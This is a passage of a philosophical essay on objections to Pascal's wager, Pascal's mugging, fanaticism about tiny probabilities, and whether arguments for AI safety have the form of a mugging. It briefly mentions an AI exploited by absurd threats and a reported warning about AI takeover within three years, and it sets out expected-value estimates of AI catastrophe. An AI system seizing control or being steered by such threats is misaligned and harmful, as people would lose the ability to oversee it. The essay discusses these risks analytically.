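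A Jansenist could reply that going to mass removes obstacles to grace, but Franklin, who reads Pascal this way, admits that even this fits badly with Jansenist determinism. A better answer is that striving is itself an effect of grace. God chooses the elect and then moves them to seek him, so people who pray may be doing so because he is already at work in them. Pascal seems to have seen his argument this way. Near the end of the note he says that its author knelt before and after writing it to pray that God would make the reader submit, which would hardly have been necessary if he had thought the arithmetic was enough. Thirouin also finds grace behind the mathematics, because in his view God has called the reader into a favourable game that the reader did nothing to earn.

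On this view the elect are all seekers, so it would be good news for a reader to find himself seeking, but the seeking would not itself benefit him. If a gene gave people a taste for liquorice and also protected them from a disease, someone who liked liquorice could be glad of it, but someone who hated it would not protect himself by eating it. If God has already chosen, taking holy water likewise cannot make someone one of the elect.

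Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since Robert Nozick published *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* in 1969. Those who think we should do whatever would be the best news about our prospects could accept a Jansenist wager, but those who think we should do whatever would bring about the best result could not. The second view seems right here, because the reader wants to be saved, not merely to look like someone whom God will save. The Jansenist can add that grace may work through Pascal's note. This explains why Pascal wrote it, but doesn't give the reader a reason to choose one option over the other.

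Voltaire's argument from the elect therefore succeeds, but only against what he calls "your system". A reader who is unsure about Jansenism can still have a reason to bet. Suppose she thinks there is a 9 in 100 chance that there is a God who chose one person in a million beforehand, and a 1 in 100 chance that there is a God who saves everyone who bets on him. Her chance of salvation is 9 in 100 million if she doesn't bet, and slightly more than 1 in 100 if she does. Both expected values are infinite, so she needs Schlesinger's rule to break the tie, and under that rule she should bet. Boullier's position was stronger than Pascal's because he did not insist that the elect are few.

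## Whether the objections apply to Pascal's mugging and to AI risk

If the reward in Pascal's wager is finite, a low enough credence that God exists is a reason to refuse the bet. In Pascal's mugging, however, the mugger waits for the sceptic to state a credence and then promises a prize large enough to make up for it.

### The mugger's offer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

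Yudkowsky chose this number because of a common rule for setting credences before seeing any evidence, under which a hypothesis loses half its credence for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. The stranger's magic powers would take many digits to describe, so his story starts with a very low credence. But "3↑↑↑↑3" adds only a few more digits, so he can raise the stakes enormously while barely lengthening the story. Yudkowsky worried that an AI programmed to calculate this way would let absurd threats determine everything it did.

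The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) makes Pascal the victim of a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay Pascal tomorrow, by magic, if he hands over his wallet now. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal says his credence that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes is one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected value of the deal is (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

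The same calculation works with lives. If Pascal has a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ in a promise to save 10²⁰ people, then handing over his wallet saves 10⁻¹⁵ × 10²⁰ = 100,000 lives in expectation, although he is almost certain that it will save nobody.

Pascal wanted his reader to believe in God, but the mugger only wants his victim to hand over his wallet, which the victim can do while still thinking the mugger is a liar. The objections about whether anyone can believe for a reward, and whether such a belief would be sincere or wrong, therefore don't apply. The choice is still forced, because walking off to think about it has the same effect as refusing to hand over the wallet. The other large difference is that everything the mugger offers is finite. Bostrom's Pascal has begun to doubt whether infinite values make sense, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

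### Whether a bigger promise deserves less belief

Voltaire objected that an interest in believing something is no proof that it is true. Applied to Pascal's mugging, this means that Pascal should not find the mugger's promise more credible because more lives are at stake. The mugger doesn't claim otherwise. He only needs Pascal's credence to stay the same as the promise grows.

Pascal has a good reason to lower his credence as the mugger promises more. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, he says there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much money. His mistake comes later, when he gives the same credence to every promise the mugger might make.

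Suppose instead that his credence in a promise to save *N* lives is never more than *k*/*N*, where *k* is a fixed number. The expected number of lives saved is then at most *N* × *k*/*N* = *k*, however large the promise. The table uses *k* = 0.00001.

| Lives promised | Expected lives if credence stays at 10⁻¹⁵ | Credence of *k*/*N* | Expected lives at that credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00001 |
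| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.00001 |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁵ | 0.00001 |

Handing over a wallet to save a hundred-thousandth of a life is a poor use of money, because a few thousand pounds donated to a good health charity can save a whole one.

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) sets out a reason, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, for credence to fall in this way. Very few people can decide the fate of very many others. Suppose that at most ten events can each settle what becomes of a person, and that at most ten people can be decisive for any one event. Then at most 100 people can decide each person's fate. Someone who decides the fates of *N* people is one of those 100 for each of the *N*, so at most 100 in every *N* people can be like him. Before looking at any evidence, Pascal should therefore have a credence of at most 100/*N* that he is one of them.

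Hanson's rule limits the expected number of lives saved, so the mugger can't keep improving his offer by promising to save more. But if that limit were 100, handing over the wallet would still be worthwhile. Pascal also needs his ordinary doubts about a stranger in an alley to lower the expected value further. Yudkowsky accordingly combines Hanson's penalty with the older penalty for complicated stories.

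The rule makes some truths impossible to believe. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of people (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When his victim refuses, he tears open the sky to show that he is serious, but the victim still refuses. No evidence that a human brain could take in would outweigh odds of a googolplex to one, because a malfunction in the brain would always be a more likely explanation. The victim would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex, since people alive now could prevent them from existing.

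Yudkowsky found a partial way out. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, seeing it raises the victim's credence in the story from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*. Multiplied by the *N* lives at stake, this comes to a billion expected lives, so the victim should pay, even though he still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever but had no better rule to offer. Voltaire should have liked that the victim responds to the evidence and not to the size of the promise.

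Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, object that lowering one's credence as the promised reward grows can be *ad hoc*. In their example, Pascal adopts a formula that lowers his credence roughly in step as the number of happy days promised rises. The mugger then brings in a boss, who says that for a promise of *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently make the same promise. When Pascal adds up the expected value of every promise the mugger might make, each further term is now about a millionth of a day instead of shrinking towards zero, so the total grows without limit. He can fix this with a steeper formula, but his only reason for choosing it is that he wants to keep his wallet.

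Hanson's argument answers this objection when the mugger promises to save other people, because the number of people who can control a given number of fates doesn't depend on Pascal's wallet. It doesn't help when the mugger offers Pascal more days of his own life, as he does in both dialogues. Pascal then has to rely on cruder reasons, such as that a liar can easily inflate the number of days he promises.

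### Opposite muggers and mixed strategies

In a supplement to his *Pensées philosophiques* (1746), Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well as Pascal. This is the many-gods objection, which says that for every god who rewards Christians there might be another who rewards Muslims, or only atheists, and each would offer an infinite prize. Applied to Pascal's mugging, the objection is that there might be an equal and opposite mugger, who will save 10²⁰ people only if Pascal keeps his wallet.

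Yudkowsky thought the argument that opposite possibilities cancel out worked better against Pascal than against the mugger. Infinite prizes are all the same size, so one can at least argue that they cancel out, whereas finite prizes cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Suppose Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is 10⁻¹⁵, and his credence that paying would have the opposite effect is 0.1% lower. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸, so with 10²⁰ lives at stake, paying still comes out ahead by 100 expected lives. It would also be odd if the mugger's promise didn't change the probabilities at all.

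Hiller and Hasan defend the objection by questioning whether the mugger's promise is evidence that he can keep it. Someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet, so his asking for one is evidence that he has no such powers. They think the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to one remote possibility and away from all the others like it. Once Pascal considers the strange things that might happen if he refuses, he has no reason to think that paying offers better prospects overall.

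This fairly describes what most people think in the alley, but it doesn't quite establish that the two sides balance. The request for a wallet makes it less likely that the mugger has magic powers. It doesn't show that, if he has them, he is as likely to reward a refusal as a payment. Hiller and Hasan therefore need the remaining possibilities to balance the two sides, and their only support for this is that Pascal is ignorant of those possibilities. Their argument is more useful for showing where cancelling fails. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. Because we know which is more likely, we can't treat the two as cancelling.

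The objection about going out for a hamburger, which philosophers call the mixed-strategy objection, requires an infinite prize, so it does not apply here, where the prize is finite. If paying the mugger now is worth 100,000 expected lives, then buying a hamburger instead, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying him later, is worth only 100.

### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Pascal could also refuse to calculate the offer's expected value. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Any cut-off above 10⁻¹⁵ would make the mugger's offer worth nothing.

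The problem with a cut-off is that any large probability is made up of small ones. A 1 in 100 risk of disaster this century is a risk of about 1 in 5 billion in any given minute. Someone who ignored everything below one in a billion could ignore the risk in each minute, and therefore in the whole century. To avoid this, a defender of the cut-off has to say which possibilities to group together before applying it, which the cut-off itself does not determine.

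Aviation shows why this matters. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, puts the risk of an engine failure causing a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. A pilot who skips one briefing adds far less risk than that, yet we admire pilots who prepare for emergencies they will probably never face, and we don't consider them victims of Pascal's mugging. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the number of commercial flights at about 100,000 a day. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk that everyone ignored would cause a crash about every ten days.

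Some philosophers go further and defend fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently great good. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show how hard this view is to avoid. Imagine you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. You can swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You would probably accept, and you can keep swapping, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you have about a 2 in 10²² chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die tonight. To avoid this, you have to refuse a swap at some point, which means turning down ten times as much life so as not to lose a thousandth of your chance of getting any.

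Beckstead and Thomas present this as a paradox and don't recommend either option. Hayden Wilkinson argues for fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly on the grounds that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient India. For instance, if extra happiness matters less the more of it there has already been, we need to know how much there was before we can decide what to do.

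These arguments suggest that a cut-off has serious drawbacks, but they don't show that Pascal should pay the mugger. A fanatic thinks some prize is large enough to be worth a wallet even at a credence of 10⁻¹⁵. But if Pascal's credence falls every time the mugger raises the prize, the mugger can never offer him that prize at that credence.

### Whether the case for AI safety is a mugging

Some arguments for working on AI safety have the same form as Pascal's mugging. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom considered risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If the Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore save 100 million expected lives.

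He then considered a future in which people settle space and live as computer simulations, with room for 10⁵² lives. Even if this figure has a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion, which is only 10²⁰.) Nobody could distinguish such a small change in risk from no change at all. The result comes almost entirely from the number of possible future lives.

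*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) presents this kind of reasoning as a mugging. A stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it, without appealing to magic. According to Hiller and Hasan, Balfour argues that expected value theory implies we should make even our smallest decisions for the sake of the distant future, and his mugger suggests that this may be a reason to abandon the theory. They reply that at least some of these remote effects cancel out, as the opposite muggers do.

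Defenders of AI safety usually answer that the risk is far higher than one in a quadrillion. Yudkowsky came to regret coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people had begun using it for any charity with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low. Price grants that a mugger could exploit the principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, but thinks this is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) denies making any argument like Pascal's wager and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

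Surveys support the claim that many experts take the risk seriously, but they don't establish a particular probability of catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since only about one in ten replied, the sample may well be unrepresentative. Field also asked how far people agreed with statements, rather than how probable they thought a catastrophe was. An earlier and much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities, and Field reports that roughly 40% of its respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%.

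Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). A warning like this may be open to other objections, but it doesn't appeal to a tiny probability.

But a high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that anyone can do much about it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, yet this is plainly a mugging, because the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is minute. Voltaire's objection about the elect works in the same way. If God has already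 chosen who will be saved, the reader has no reason to bet, however wonderful heaven is. Thornley nonetheless thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough that trying to do so isn't a Pascal's mugging.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a large safety effort would cut that risk to 9.99%.

- The whole effort: 0.1 × 1/1,000 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives
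- A donor who supplies a millionth of it: 800,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.8 expected lives

The donor's own chance of averting the catastrophe is only 1 in 10 billion because the donor is one of many people whose contributions have a noticeable effect together. The effect of one pilot's briefing is small for the same reason. If the whole effort costs £1 billion, the donor's share is £1,000, and saving an expected 0.8 of a life for that amount compares well with the best health charities, even without counting future generations.

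A sceptic can reply that all these numbers need evidence. Field notes that one prominent researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and another at effectively zero. There is even less evidence about how much a safety effort would reduce the risk. If it cut the risk by a hundred-thousandth instead of a thousandth, the donor's £1,000 would save 0.008 of a life, or one life for every £125,000. Some safety work might also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. If the donor's project is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm, the expected number of lives saved falls from 0.8 to 0.016. The opposite mugger is a much stronger objection here than in Pascal's mugging, because people who work on AI safety disagree about which projects do harm.

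Price answers that decisions about new risks always depend on rough estimates by experts. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, nobody had run large statistical trials. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman asked put it at about 1 in 100. The example is a good reason to take AI engineers' warnings seriously, but it is less help to a donor, who has to know whether a particular project will work. NASA could have prevented the deaths on *Challenger* by postponing the launch, and no single donation to AI safety has such a clear effect.

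The physicist Adrian Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, has argued on both sides of this problem. In 2000, some physicists were defending collider experiments against speculation that they might create particles that would destroy the Earth. Kent objected that a bound of 2 in 100,000 on the probability was not reassuring, since it still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive. He now wants more research into physics beyond quantum theory, partly because a discovery there could transform computing and AI, and he recognises that this argument could be called a Pascal's mugging. He says that before we let large expected values sway us, we need at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses with similar or higher expected impact.

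The lower bound on credence stops people from defending a project just because their credence is above zero, and the upper bound on impact stops them from offsetting a low credence by imagining a larger future. To show that a project is worth much, they would also need a lower bound on its impact. The mugger can't supply any of these bounds. Advocates of AI safety can cap the impact by counting only the 8 billion people now alive. They find it harder to set the lower bound on credence, especially for how much a given project would reduce the risk, and a donor would still have to compare that project with work on pandemics or nuclear war.
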